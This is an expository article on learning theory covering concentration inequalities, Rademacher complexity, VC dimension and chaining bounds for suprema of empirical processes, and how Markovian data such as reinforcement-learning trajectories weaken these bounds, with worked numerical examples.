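# Concentration of suprema of random processes, and its use in analysing learning algorithms and reinforcement learning

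## Why learning theory needs to bound a supremum, and what Markovian data change

A learning algorithm takes a sample of data and returns a function, such as a spam filter or a forecast of tomorrow's demand. Statistical learning theory studies how well such a function will do on new data. The obvious estimate is the function's average error on the sample, but this tends to be too low because the algorithm chose the function for doing well there. Learning theorists usually bound the gap between the average error on the sample and the true average error for every function the algorithm could have returned, all at once. The largest of those gaps is the supremum of an empirical process. It changes from sample to sample, but with enough data it is nearly always close to its own average. Concentration inequalities make this precise.

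Most of the theory assumes independent observations. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions, the data often come as one long path in which each state depends on the one before. Observations in economic time series are also dependent. The classical tools have to be modified for such data, with some loss.

### One function, fixed in advance

Suppose $X_1,\dots,X_n$ are independent draws from a distribution $\mu$, and $f$ is a function with values between $a$ and $b$. Write $\mu(f)$ for the true average of $f$ and $\mu_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(X_i)$ for its average on the sample. For a classifier, each $X_i$ is an example together with its correct label, and $f$ equals 1 where the classifier errs and 0 elsewhere. Then $\mu(f)$ is the true error rate (the *risk*) and $\mu_n(f)$ is the error rate on the sample (the *empirical risk*). Wassily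 Hoeffding proved in 1963 that for every $\varepsilon>0$

$$\Pr\big(|\mu_n(f)-\mu(f)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{(b-a)^2}\Big).$$

Equivalently, as Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi write in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, the gap is at most $(b-a)\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

To prove the inequality, let $S=\sum_i (f(X_i)-\mu(f))$. For any $t>0$, the probability that $S$ exceeds $n\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-tn\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E\,e^{tS}$. Because the $X_i$ are independent, the expectation is a product of $n$ factors, and Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most $\exp(t^2(b-a)^2/8)$. Choosing $t=4\varepsilon/(b-a)^2$ gives the exponent above, and the same argument for $-S$ accounts for the factor of 2 in front. The proof uses independence only to factor the expectation, and that step fails for a Markov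 chain.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of $f$. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance $\sigma^2$ of $f(X)$. If $|f-\mu(f)|\le c$, then, in the form that Jiang, Sun and Fan (2018), in *Bernstein's Inequality for General Markov Chains*, give for independent data,

$$\Pr\big(\mu_n(f)-\mu(f)>\varepsilon\big)\le\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2(\sigma^2+c\varepsilon/3)}\Big).$$

Bernstein's bound can be much smaller than Hoeffding's. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of examples and is tested on 100,000 of them. Hoeffding's one-sided bound on the chance that the measured error rate exceeds the true rate by at least a tenth of that rate ($\varepsilon=0.001$) is 0.82, which is too large to be useful. Bernstein's is below 0.008. For small deviations, Bernstein's bound is essentially a Gaussian tail with the function's own variance. For large ones, the $c\varepsilon/3$ term dominates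 and the tail is heavier, more like that of a Poisson variable.

### A function chosen after seeing the data

Neither inequality applies to a function chosen using the same sample. Suppose 1,000 classifiers label every example by a coin toss, so that each has a true error rate of 50%, and we test them all on the same 100 examples. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of 34 or fewer errors is below 0.6%. Yet the best of the 1,000 makes 34 or fewer errors more than half the time. If we select that classifier, its measured error rate will be about 34%, although its true error rate is still 50%.

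Bousquet and colleagues consider the extreme case where every possible classifier is allowed. For any sample, one of these classifiers memorises the sample's labels and gives the wrong answer everywhere else. Its empirical risk is 0 and its true risk is 1, provided no single example has positive probability. This doesn't contradict Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large gap between empirical and true risk for one fixed function. The samples that produce a large gap differ from function to function, so with enough functions almost every sample can produce a large gap for at least one of them.

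With finitely many functions the fix is crude but easy: add up the probabilities of all the unlucky sets. For $N$ functions with values in $\{0,1\}$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of them satisfies

$$\mu(f)\le\mu_n(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\log N+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the coin-tossers, at $\delta=0.05$, the margin grows from 0.12 for a single classifier to 0.22 for all 1,000. The increase is modest because the number of functions enters only through its logarithm. But the union bound ignores the dependence between the functions' gaps, even though two classifiers that disagree on one example in a thousand have nearly the same gap. Most classes used in practice, including linear predictors, are also infinite, so a bound that depends on $\log N$ gives no guarantee for them.

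### From excess risk to the supremum

Let $\mathcal F$ be the *function class*, the set of functions (here losses) among which the algorithm may choose. The most studied algorithm is empirical risk minimisation, which returns a function $\hat f$ in $\mathcal F$ with the smallest $\mu_n(f)$. Let $f^*$ be the function in $\mathcal F$ with the smallest true risk. The *excess risk* of $\hat f$ over the class is $\mu(\hat f)-\mu(f^*)$. (A poor class adds a further shortfall, the approximation error, which no amount of data will cure.) Adding and subtracting sample averages gives

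$$\mu(\hat f)-\mu(f^*)=\big[\mu(\hat f)-\mu_n(\hat f)\big]+\big[\mu_n(\hat f)-\mu_n(f^*)\big]+\big[\mu_n(f^*)-\mu(f^*)\big].$$

The bracket comparing $\hat f$ with $f^*$ on the sample is never positive, because $\hat f$ minimises the sample average. The gap at $f^*$ concerns a function that does not depend on the data, so Hoeffding's inequality deals with it. All the difficulty sits in the gap at $\hat f$. Nobody knows beforehand which function $\hat f$ will be, so the argument replaces its gap by the worst one in the class. Doing the same at $f^*$, for simplicity, gives

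$$\mu(\hat f)-\mu(f^*)\le 2\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mu_n(f)-\mu(f)\big|.$$

The collection of gaps $\mu_n(f)-\mu(f)$, one for each $f$ in $\mathcal F$, is the *empirical process*. Probabilists often work with sums instead of averages and write

$$Z=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(X_i)-\mu(f)\big)\Big|,$$

so that the excess risk is at most $2Z/n$. Bounding $Z$ splits into two tasks: bound the expected supremum $\mathbb E Z$, then bound how far $Z$ strays from it. For functions with values in $[0,1]$ and independent data, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, state a version of the deviation bound in which $Z/n$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of its expectation with probability at least $1-2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$. At $n=100{,}000$ that means within 0.0043, 95% of the time, and the figure is the same for ten functions as for infinitely many. The richness of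 the class enters only through $\mathbb E Z$, which a quantity known as Rademacher complexity pins down to within constants. Talagrand's inequality sharpens the deviation part in the way that Bernstein's sharpens Hoeffding's.

Bartlett and colleagues point out that in many situations, replacing the gap at $\hat f$ by the worst gap over the class gives a bound that is within a constant factor of the best possible without stronger assumptions. But if some function in the class has positive variance, the supremum shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt n$, while the excess risk can shrink faster, for instance when a function in a simple class predicts perfectly.

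A more serious limitation is that a bound on the supremum over everything a large neural network could represent can't explain why trained networks often predict well despite fitting noisy training data almost perfectly. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that such a network splits into a simple part, to which the classical argument applies, and a complicated part that fits the noise and does little harm to the network's predictions. They prove this in specific settings, mostly linear ones.

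### Data from one path

A Markov chain is a random sequence $X_1,X_2,\dots$ in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state. Its transition kernel $P(x,B)$ is the probability of moving from state $x$ into the set $B$. A distribution $\mu$ is *stationary* for the chain if, whenever $X_t$ has distribution $\mu$, so does $X_{t+1}$. From here on, $\mu(f)$ is the average of $f$ under the stationary distribution, which is the long-run average along the path.

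The same small chain will serve as a test case for several methods. It has two states and switches between them with probability 0.05 at each step. The function $f$ equals $+1$ on one state and $-1$ on the other, and the path has $n=100{,}000$ steps. By symmetry the stationary distribution gives each state probability ½, so $\mu(f)=0$ and $f$ has variance 1. The transition matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix}$$

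has eigenvalues 1 and $\lambda=0.9$. One step ahead, the expected value of $f$ is $0.95-0.05=0.9$ times its present value, so $k$ steps ahead it is $0.9^k$ times, and that is also the correlation between $f(X_t)$ and $f(X_{t+k})$. Summing over all pairs of times, for a chain that starts from $\mu$,

$$\frac1n\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^n f(X_t)\Big)\;\longrightarrow\;1+2\sum_{k\ge1}\lambda^k=\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}=\frac{1.9}{0.1}=19.$$

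Independent data would give 1. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent draws that would give the same accuracy, is therefore $100{,}000/19\approx5{,}263$. This is plausible because the path consists of runs of identical values, 20 steps long on average, so 100,000 steps contain about 5,000 runs. Every function on two states is a constant plus a multiple of this $f$, so the example shows how well a method handles dependence but not how well it handles a rich class of functions.

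For other chains, we need more general measures of how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. The *mixing time* is the smallest number of steps after which the chain's distribution is within ¼ of $\mu$ in this distance, whatever the starting state. In the example, the distance after $t$ steps is $0.9^t/2$, which first falls below ¼ at $t=7$.

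The *β-mixing coefficient* compares past and future directly. Bradley (2005), in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions*, defines it for a gap of $k$ steps as

$$\beta(k)=\sup\;\frac12\sum_{i,j}\big|\Pr(A_i\cap B_j)-\Pr(A_i)\Pr(B_j)\big|.$$

The events $A_i$ partition the outcomes up to some time, and the $B_j$ partition the outcomes from $k$ steps later onward. The supremum is over all such finite partitions (and over the time, if the sequence is not stationary). The coefficient is 0 for independent data and never exceeds 1. For a stationary Markov chain, it depends only on the two states at the ends of the gap. In the example, the probability of each of the four pairs of end states differs from ¼ by $0.9^k/4$, so $\beta(k)=0.9^k/2$.

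A chain is *geometrically ergodic* if, from almost every starting point $x$, its distance from $\mu$ after $k$ steps is at most $a(x)e^{-ck}$ for some $c>0$. A stationary chain is geometrically ergodic if and only if $\beta(k)$ decays exponentially fast, a theorem that Bradley traces through several papers. The factor $a(x)$ may be unbounded in $x$, so a geometrically ergodic chain on an unbounded space need not have a finite mixing time. This is why some later results assume geometric ergodicity and others make the stronger assumption of a finite mixing time.

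### What survives for one function

For a single function, Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018) proved in *Hoeffding's Lemma for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning* that Hoeffding's inequality holds for a stationary chain if $n$ is replaced by $n(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. In general, $\lambda$ is the largest factor by which one step of the chain can scale the root mean square under $\mu$ of a function with mean zero. They also showed that the factor $(1+\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$ dividing $n$ cannot be smaller. Their extremal chain keeps its current state with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise redraws it from $\mu$. With $\lambda=0.9$ and two equally likely states, half of the redraws land on the other state, so this is the chain above. With 95% confidence, its average over 100,000 steps lies within 0.037 of zero, compared with 0.0086 for independent draws. Starting from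 a known state instead of from $\mu$ only doubles the bound on the failure probability.

Markovian data weaken Bernstein's inequality more. In the version of Jiang and colleagues, the variance term again grows by a factor of 19, and the coefficient of $c\varepsilon$ rises from $1/3$ to $5/(1-\lambda)=50$, so the large-deviation regime starts at a much smaller $\varepsilon$.

Boundedness also matters more for Markovian data than for independent data. For independent data, Hoeffding-type bounds extend to Gaussian variables. Fan and colleagues show that this extension fails for the same stay-or-redraw chain when its stationary distribution is a standard Gaussian. The chain can draw a value above $x$, with probability roughly $e^{-x^2/2}$, and then stay at that value for all $n$ steps, with probability $\lambda^{n-1}$. A Hoeffding-type bound with any fixed factor $\alpha$ would require the sum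 to exceed $nx$ with probability at most about $e^{-nx^2/(2\alpha)}$, which is far smaller than $\lambda^{n-1}e^{-x^2/2}$ when $n>\alpha$ and $x$ is large.

The supremum is harder to bound because the standard proofs for independent data change one observation and hold the rest fixed, while on a path, changing one state alters the distribution of everything after it. Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh (2026), in *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data*, bound the supremum for β-mixing data and recover the classical rate for empirical risk minimisation, with an effective sample size $m$ in place of $n$. The analyst chooses $m$. A larger $m$ shrinks the terms that measure the richness of the class, but the bound also contains the β-mixing coefficient at a gap of about $n/m$ steps, and this coefficient grows as the gap shortens. On the two-state chain, $m=5{,}263$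 means a gap of 18 steps and $\beta(18)\approx0.075$, which is far too large. Reducing β to $10^{-6}$ requires a gap of about 125 steps, which leaves $m\approx800$. Some of that loss in effective sample size comes from the method of proof rather than the chain.

### Decision processes

In reinforcement learning, the chain also depends on an agent's actions. In a *Markov decision process*, an agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a random next state $s'$, whose distribution depends only on $s$ and $a$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule, possibly random, for choosing the action from the state. Running a policy produces a *trajectory* $s_0,a_0,r_0,s_1,a_1,r_1,\dots$, and as long as the policy stays fixed, the pairs $(s_t,a_t)$ form a Markov chain. The policy that generated the data is called the behaviour policy, and it may differ from the one the algorithm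 is meant to learn.

The *value function* of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with rewards $t$ steps ahead counted at a discount $\gamma^t$, where $0\le\gamma<1$:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

A *Bellman operator* turns a guess $g$ of future value into reward plus discounted expected next value. The version for the best achievable value is

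$$(\mathcal T g)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\max_{a'}g(s',a')\big],$$

and the version $\mathcal T^\pi$ for a fixed policy replaces the maximum by the average over the actions that $\pi$ would take. If two guesses differ by at most $d$ everywhere, their images differ by at most $\gamma d$. Repeated application therefore converges to a single fixed point, which is $Q^\pi$ for $\mathcal T^\pi$ and the optimal value function for $\mathcal T$. With no choice of action, a reward equal to $f$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the two-state chain has values $\pm1/(1-0.99\cdot0.9)\approx\pm9.17$.

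An algorithm that does not know the transition probabilities has to estimate $\mathcal T g$ from the trajectory, by regressing $r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}g(s_{t+1},a')$ on $(s_t,a_t)$. Fitted Q-iteration repeats this regression, and each round takes as $g$ the function fitted in the previous round, often on the same data. In that case the regression target and the new fitted function both depend on the sample. A guarantee therefore has to hold for every possible pair of $g$ and fitted function, so the supremum is over pairs of functions, and the data come from a single dependent path.

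## Bounding the expected supremum for independent data: symmetrisation and chaining

Almost any function of independent observations, however complicated, stays close to its average if no single observation affects it much (van Handel, 2014, *Probability in High Dimension*). This result can be used to bound the fluctuations of a supremum, but no comparably general method bounds its average. For a supremum, similar functions have similar gaps, so the average depends on how many substantially different functions the class contains.

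Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent draws from $\mu$, and let $\mathcal F$ be a class of bounded functions. The standard argument first uses symmetrisation to replace the unknown averages $\mu(f)$ with random signs, then uses chaining to bound the signed sums by counting how many functions in $\mathcal F$ can be told apart at each of many levels of resolution.

### Symmetrisation, line by line

Draw a second sample $X_1',\dots,X_n'$ from $\mu$, independent of the first. It exists only in the proof. Write $\mathbb E'$ for the average over the second sample alone. Since $\mu(f)=\mathbb E'f(X_i')$,

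$$\mathbb E Z=\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\mathbb E'\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(X_i)-f(X_i')\big)\Big|\le\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(X_i)-f(X_i')\big)\Big|.\tag{1}$$

The inequality holds because the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values, and the supremum of averages is at most the average of the suprema.

Now fix any signs $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$, each $+1$ or $-1$. Wherever $\varepsilon_i=-1$, exchange $X_i$ and $X_i'$. The exchange flips the sign of the $i$-th term and changes nothing else in the sum. It also leaves the joint distribution of all $2n$ variables unchanged, because they are independent and identically distributed. So for every choice of signs

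$$\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(X_i)-f(X_i')\big)\Big|=\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i\big(f(X_i)-f(X_i')\big)\Big|.\tag{2}$$

**Line (2) is where the proof needs independence within the sample.** Since it holds for every choice of signs, it holds on average when the signs are independent fair coin tosses. The triangle inequality splits the right-hand side into two sums with the same distribution, and therefore

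$$\mathbb E Z\le 2\,\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i f(X_i)\Big|.\tag{3}$$

Line (1) still holds on a stationary Markov path, since it only needs the second path to be independent of the first and each $X_i'$ to have distribution $\mu$. Line (2) fails because exchanging $X_i$ and $X_i'$ at a single time can change the joint distribution of the two paths. For example, suppose we run the two-state chain twice, independently, for three observations each. The first run stays on one given state while the second stays on the other with probability $\frac14(0.95)^4\approx0.2$. If we exchange the middle observations, both paths switch state twice, which has probability $\frac14(0.05)^4\approx0.0000016$.

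The conclusion fails too. Let $\mathcal F$ contain only the $\pm1$-valued function $f$ of that chain, with $n=100{,}000$. The sum $\sum_i f(X_i)$ has variance about $19n$, so its average absolute value is about 1,100. Multiplying by random signs turns the terms into independent coin tosses, so the right-hand side of (3) is only about 505. Versions of the argument for dependent data have to exchange something other than single observations, or replace the signed sum with another quantity, such as the sequential Rademacher complexity.

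### Rademacher complexity

For a given sample, the *empirical Rademacher complexity* of the class is

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E_\varepsilon\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i f(X_i)\Big|,$$

where $\mathbb E_\varepsilon$ averages over the signs only. Its average over samples is the Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$, and (3) becomes $\mathbb E Z/n\le2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)$. It measures how well the class can match pure noise. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved general risk bounds in terms of it and applied them to decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines. Its attraction is that it depends on the data: an analyst can draw random signs and search the class for the function that matches them best. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson later restricted that search to functions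 with small empirical error, in *Local Rademacher Complexities* (2005), to get faster rates.

A single function with values in $[-1,1]$ has complexity at most $1/\sqrt n$. The class of all functions with values in $\{0,1\}$ has complexity at least ½ on any sample without repeated points, because for any signs, some function in the class equals 1 exactly at the points with the more common sign. The bound on the gap is then at least 1, which is vacuous because the gap for such functions never exceeds 1.

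Symmetrisation loses at most a constant factor. Write $\bar f=f-\mu(f)$. Running the same steps backwards gives

$$\mathbb E\sup_f\Big|\sum_i\varepsilon_i\bar f(X_i)\Big|\le\mathbb E\sup_f\Big|\sum_i\varepsilon_i\big(f(X_i)-f(X_i')\big)\Big|=\mathbb E\sup_f\Big|\sum_i\big(f(X_i)-f(X_i')\big)\Big|\le2\,\mathbb E Z.$$

So for functions with mean zero, the expected suprema of the signed sum and the original sum are within a factor of 2 of each other.

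### From losses to predictors

The supremum runs over losses, but it is usually easier to work with the predictors. Suppose predictor $h$ has loss $\varphi_i(h(x_i))$ on observation $i$, where each $\varphi_i$ is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning $|\varphi_i(a)-\varphi_i(b)|\le L|a-b|$. The *contraction principle* is the inequality

$$\mathbb E_\varepsilon\sup_h\sum_i\varepsilon_i\varphi_i(h(x_i))\le L\;\mathbb E_\varepsilon\sup_h\sum_i\varepsilon_i h(x_i).$$

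The proof removes one $\varphi_i$ at a time. Fix every sign except $\varepsilon_1$ and collect the other terms in $u(h)$. The average over $\varepsilon_1$ is

$$\tfrac12\sup_{h,g}\big[u(h)+u(g)+\varphi_1(h(x_1))-\varphi_1(g(x_1))\big]\le\tfrac12\sup_{h,g}\big[u(h)+u(g)+L|h(x_1)-g(x_1)|\big].$$

Swapping $h$ and $g$ does not change $u(h)+u(g)$, so the supremum is the same without the absolute value. The right-hand side is then the average over $\varepsilon_1$ of $\sup_h[u(h)+\varepsilon_1Lh(x_1)]$. The same argument applies to the other observations.

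This version has no absolute value around the sum. With one, the usual statement needs $\varphi_i(0)=0$ and an extra factor of 2. The one-sided version is enough to bound excess risk. The gap at $f^*$ has mean zero, so the expected excess risk is at most $\mathbb E\sup_f(\mu(f)-\mu_n(f))$, which is at most twice the one-sided complexity.

Suppose the predictors are linear, $h(x)=\langle w,x\rangle$, with $\|w\|\le1$ and $\|x\|\le1$. The supremum over $w$ of $\langle w,\sum_i\varepsilon_ix_i\rangle$ is the length of $\sum_i\varepsilon_ix_i$. The cross terms in its mean square are zero, so the mean square is at most $n$. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most $1/\sqrt n$, regardless of the number of features. With labels in $[-1,1]$, squared error is 4-Lipschitz over the range of the predictions, so at $n=100{,}000$ the expected excess risk is at most $2\cdot4/\sqrt n\approx0.025$.

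The error count of a classifier is not a Lipschitz function of its score, because a tiny change in the score can flip the label. One therefore has to either count the label patterns that the classifiers can produce on the sample, or replace the error count with a Lipschitz loss that bounds it from above.

### Counting functions

*Massart's lemma* handles finite classes. If $A$ is a set of $N$ vectors in $\mathbb R^n$, each of length at most $r$, then

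$$\mathbb E_\varepsilon\max_{a\in A}\sum_i\varepsilon_ia_i\le r\sqrt{2\log N}.$$

To prove it, write $M$ for the maximum and take any $t>0$. Then

$$e^{t\,\mathbb E M}\le\mathbb E\,e^{tM}\le\sum_{a\in A}\prod_i\frac{e^{ta_i}+e^{-ta_i}}2\le N e^{t^2r^2/2},$$

so $\mathbb E M\le(\log N)/t+tr^2/2$, and $t=\sqrt{2\log N}/r$ gives the lemma. For $N$ functions with values in $[-1,1]$, the vectors $(f(X_1),\dots,f(X_n))$ have length at most $\sqrt n$, and the one-sided complexity is at most $\sqrt{2\log N/n}$. Adding the negative of every function to the class restores the absolute value and replaces $N$ by $2N$.

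For a finite class, symmetrisation does not improve on a direct union bound and adds a factor of 2. It is useful because $N$ no longer has to be the number of functions. Once the sample is fixed, functions that agree on it give the same vector. For a class of functions with values in $\{0,1\}$, $N$ can therefore be the number of distinct patterns of zeros and ones that the class produces on the $n$ sample points.

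The *VC dimension* $d$ (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of points that the class *shatters*, meaning that it produces every possible pattern on them. Threshold functions, which equal 1 up to some point $t$ and 0 beyond it, have VC dimension 1, since none of them is 0 at the smaller of two points and 1 at the larger. Linear classifiers on $k$ features, with an intercept, have VC dimension $k+1$. The Sauer–Shelah lemma bounds the number of patterns on $n\ge d$ points by $\sum_{j\le d}\binom nj\le(en/d)^d$.

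The lemma follows from a stronger fact: a set of patterns shatters at least as many subsets of the points (counting the empty one) as it has patterns. The proof is by induction on $n$. We split the patterns into two groups by their value at the last point, then delete that point. By induction, each group shatters at least as many subsets of the remaining points as it has patterns. If both groups shatter the same subset $I$, it is counted twice, but the full set of patterns shatters both $I$ and $I$ with the last point added. The full set therefore shatters at least as many subsets as it has patterns. Since no shattered subset has more than $d$ points, the number of patterns is at most the number of subsets of size at most $d$.

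Massart's lemma then bounds the complexity by about $\sqrt{2d\log(en/d)/n}$. For a linear classifier on 10 features and 100,000 examples, that is 0.047, so the expected supremum is at most 0.095. The bound is this small because the number of patterns grows polynomially in $n$ rather than like $2^n$. The factor $\log(en/d)$ is an artefact of the method, since Massart's lemma, like the union bound, ignores how close two patterns are.

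### Chaining

Real-valued classes need a notion of nearness anyway. Measure the distance between functions on the sample by

$$\|f-g\|_n=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(X_i)-g(X_i)\big)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

and let the *covering number* $N(u)$ be the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within $u$ of one of them. Let $c$ be the largest $\|f\|_n$ in the class. What Duchi (2021), in *Sub-Gaussian Processes and Chaining*, calls the naive idea is to discretise the class and take a maximum. Applying Massart's lemma to a single cover gives a complexity of at most

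$$u+c\sqrt{\frac{2\log N(u)}n}.$$

A small $u$ needs a large cover, and the bound multiplies the logarithm of the cover's size by the full length $c$. Chaining writes each function as a coarse approximation plus a series of smaller and smaller corrections, so the logarithms of large cover sizes multiply only short lengths.

Set $u_j=c\,2^{-j}$. For $j\ge1$ let $T_j$ be a smallest cover at radius $u_j$, and let $\pi_j(f)$ be the member of $T_j$ nearest to $f$. Start from $\pi_0(f)=0$, which is within $u_0=c$ of everything. Then for any number $J$ of levels

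$$f=\big(f-\pi_J(f)\big)+\sum_{j=1}^J\big(\pi_j(f)-\pi_{j-1}(f)\big).$$

The remainder is at most $u_J$ in distance, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it adds at most $u_J$ to the complexity, whatever the signs.

At level $j$, the correction $\pi_j(f)-\pi_{j-1}(f)$ has length at most $u_j+u_{j-1}=3u_j$. However many functions the class contains, there are at most $N(u_j)N(u_{j-1})\le N(u_j)^2$ different corrections at that level. Massart's lemma, with $r=3u_j\sqrt n$, bounds the contribution of the level by

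$$\frac{3u_j}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2\log N(u_j)^2}=\frac{6u_j}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\log N(u_j)}.$$

Finally, turn the sum into an integral. The interval from $u_{j+1}$ to $u_j$ has length $u_j/2$, and the covering number is at least $N(u_j)$ all along it, so $u_j\sqrt{\log N(u_j)}$ is at most twice the integral of $\sqrt{\log N(u)}$ over that interval. Given a cut-off $\eta<c/2$, stop at the last level $J$ with $u_{J+1}\ge\eta$. Then $u_J<4\eta$, and adding the levels gives *Dudley's entropy integral bound* on the one-sided complexity:

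$$\mathbb E_\varepsilon\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_i\varepsilon_if(X_i)\le4\eta+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\eta^{c/2}\sqrt{\log N(u)}\,du.$$

For a class with finite VC dimension $d$, the integral removes the logarithm. Suppose $m$ functions with values in $\{0,1\}$ are pairwise more than $u$ apart. A random sample point then distinguishes each pair with probability above $u^2$, so some set of about $2\log m/u^2$ sample points distinguishes every pair. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, $m$ is then at most about $(2e\log m/(du^2))^d$, and solving for $m$ gives $m\le(C/u)^{4d}$ for some constant $C$. This bound does not depend on the sample size, and $\sqrt{\log(C/u)}$ is integrable near zero, so the complexity is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$.

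One can also chain without symmetrising, by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the gap of $f-g$, but then the distance between $f$ and $g$ has to be their largest difference at any point. Two distinct thresholds differ by 1 somewhere, however close they are, so no finite set of thresholds covers the class at any radius below 1. Symmetrisation allows the weaker distance $\|\cdot\|_n$, and a method for dependent data that doesn't symmetrise needs a substitute.

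### Thresholds in numbers

Let $\mu$ be the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ and let $\mathcal F$ consist of the threshold functions $f_t$, where $f_t(x)=1$ if $x\le t$ and $0$ otherwise. The supremum is then the largest distance between the true and empirical distribution functions.

For the crude method, put $K$ equal steps on $[0,1]$. A threshold between two grid points has a gap at most $1/K$ worse than that of a neighbouring grid point, because both $\mu(f_t)$ and $\mu_n(f_t)$ increase with $t$. Each gap on the grid obeys Hoeffding's bound, so the calculation behind Massart's lemma gives

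$$\frac{\mathbb E Z}n\le\frac1K+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K)}{2n}}.$$

At $n=100{,}000$ the best grid has about 2,600 steps, and the bound is 0.0069. The best $K$ grows roughly like $\sqrt n$, so the bound shrinks like $\sqrt{\log n/n}$.

Chaining uses the distance $\|f_s-f_t\|_n$, whose square is the fraction of the sample that lies between $s$ and $t$. About $1/(2u^2)$ thresholds therefore cover the class at radius $u$, or $1/u^2$ once the negatives are included. The entropy integral from 0 to ½ is about 0.9, so the complexity is at most about $11/\sqrt n$. The expected supremum is then at most about $22/\sqrt n$, which no longer has the $\sqrt{\log n}$ factor.

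The number, though, is 0.07, ten times worse than the grid. The true value is close to $0.87/\sqrt n=0.0027$, from Kolmogorov's limit law. Measured in units of $1/\sqrt n$, the grid bound is 2.2 at a hundred thousand observations and 2.8 at ten billion, and it would reach 22 only at sample sizes with more than 800 digits. For thresholds the gain from chaining is purely a matter of the rate. (A sharper inequality exists for this one class: Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz, with a constant that Massart settled in 1990, showed that $\Pr(Z/n>\varepsilon)\le2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, exactly Hoeffding's bound for a single threshold.)

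Chaining is more useful for richer classes. Take the functions on $[0,1]$ that start at 0 and change by at most $|x-y|$ between $x$ and $y$. Zigzag functions that go up or down at slope 1 on each interval of length $u$ cover this class, so $N(u)\le2^{\lceil1/u\rceil}$ and $\log N(u)$ grows like $1/u$. The best single cover gives a complexity bound of about $2.1\,n^{-1/3}$. Dudley's integral still converges, and gives about $15\,n^{-1/2}$. The chaining bound is the smaller of the two from about 150,000 observations, and at ten million it is 0.0048, compared with 0.0098 for the single cover.

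### When Dudley's integral is too large

Chaining as above takes the worst function separately at each level. To see what this loses, index the levels by the size of the cover instead of its radius, and let $T_k$ have at most $2^{2^k}$ members, so that $\sqrt{\log|T_k|}$ is about $2^{k/2}$. Up to constants, Dudley's bound is the smallest value of $\sum_k2^{k/2}\sup_f d(f,T_k)$, where $d(f,T_k)$ is the distance from $f$ to the nearest member of $T_k$. *Talagrand's functional* has the supremum outside the sum:

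$$\gamma_2(\mathcal F,d)=\inf_{(T_k)}\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\,\sum_{k\ge0}2^{k/2}\,d(f,T_k).$$

Amorino and colleagues use an equivalent definition, based on nested partitions of the class and the diameters of their cells, to extend the method to dependent data. With independent data, the complexity is at most a constant times $\gamma_2(\mathcal F,\|\cdot\|_n)/\sqrt n$. The proof, called *generic chaining*, changes the one above by taking a union bound over all levels at once, so that the bound for each function sums only that function's corrections.

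The two bounds differ when different functions are badly approximated at different levels. For example, let $g_1,\dots,g_N$ be independent standard Gaussian variables, and consider the supremum of $g_i/\sqrt{1+\log i}$ over $i\le N$. For every $N$, the probability that it exceeds 2 is at most $e^{-2}\sum_i i^{-2}\approx0.22$, and its expectation also stays bounded as $N$ grows. But a point with $1/\sqrt{1+\log i}\ge u$ is more than $u$ away from every other point, so a cover at radius $u$ must contain about $e^{1/u^2}$ points. Hence $\sqrt{\log N(u)}$ is about $1/u$, and the entropy integral grows like $\frac12\log\log N$.

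For generic chaining, let $T_k$ contain the first $2^{2^k}-1$ points and the last one, which is nearly at the origin. Point $i$ is in $T_k$ once $2^k \ge \log_2(i+1)$. Before that, its terms in the chaining sum are at most $2^{k/2}\sqrt2/\sqrt{1+\log i}$. These bounds form a geometric series whose sum is bounded uniformly in $i$.

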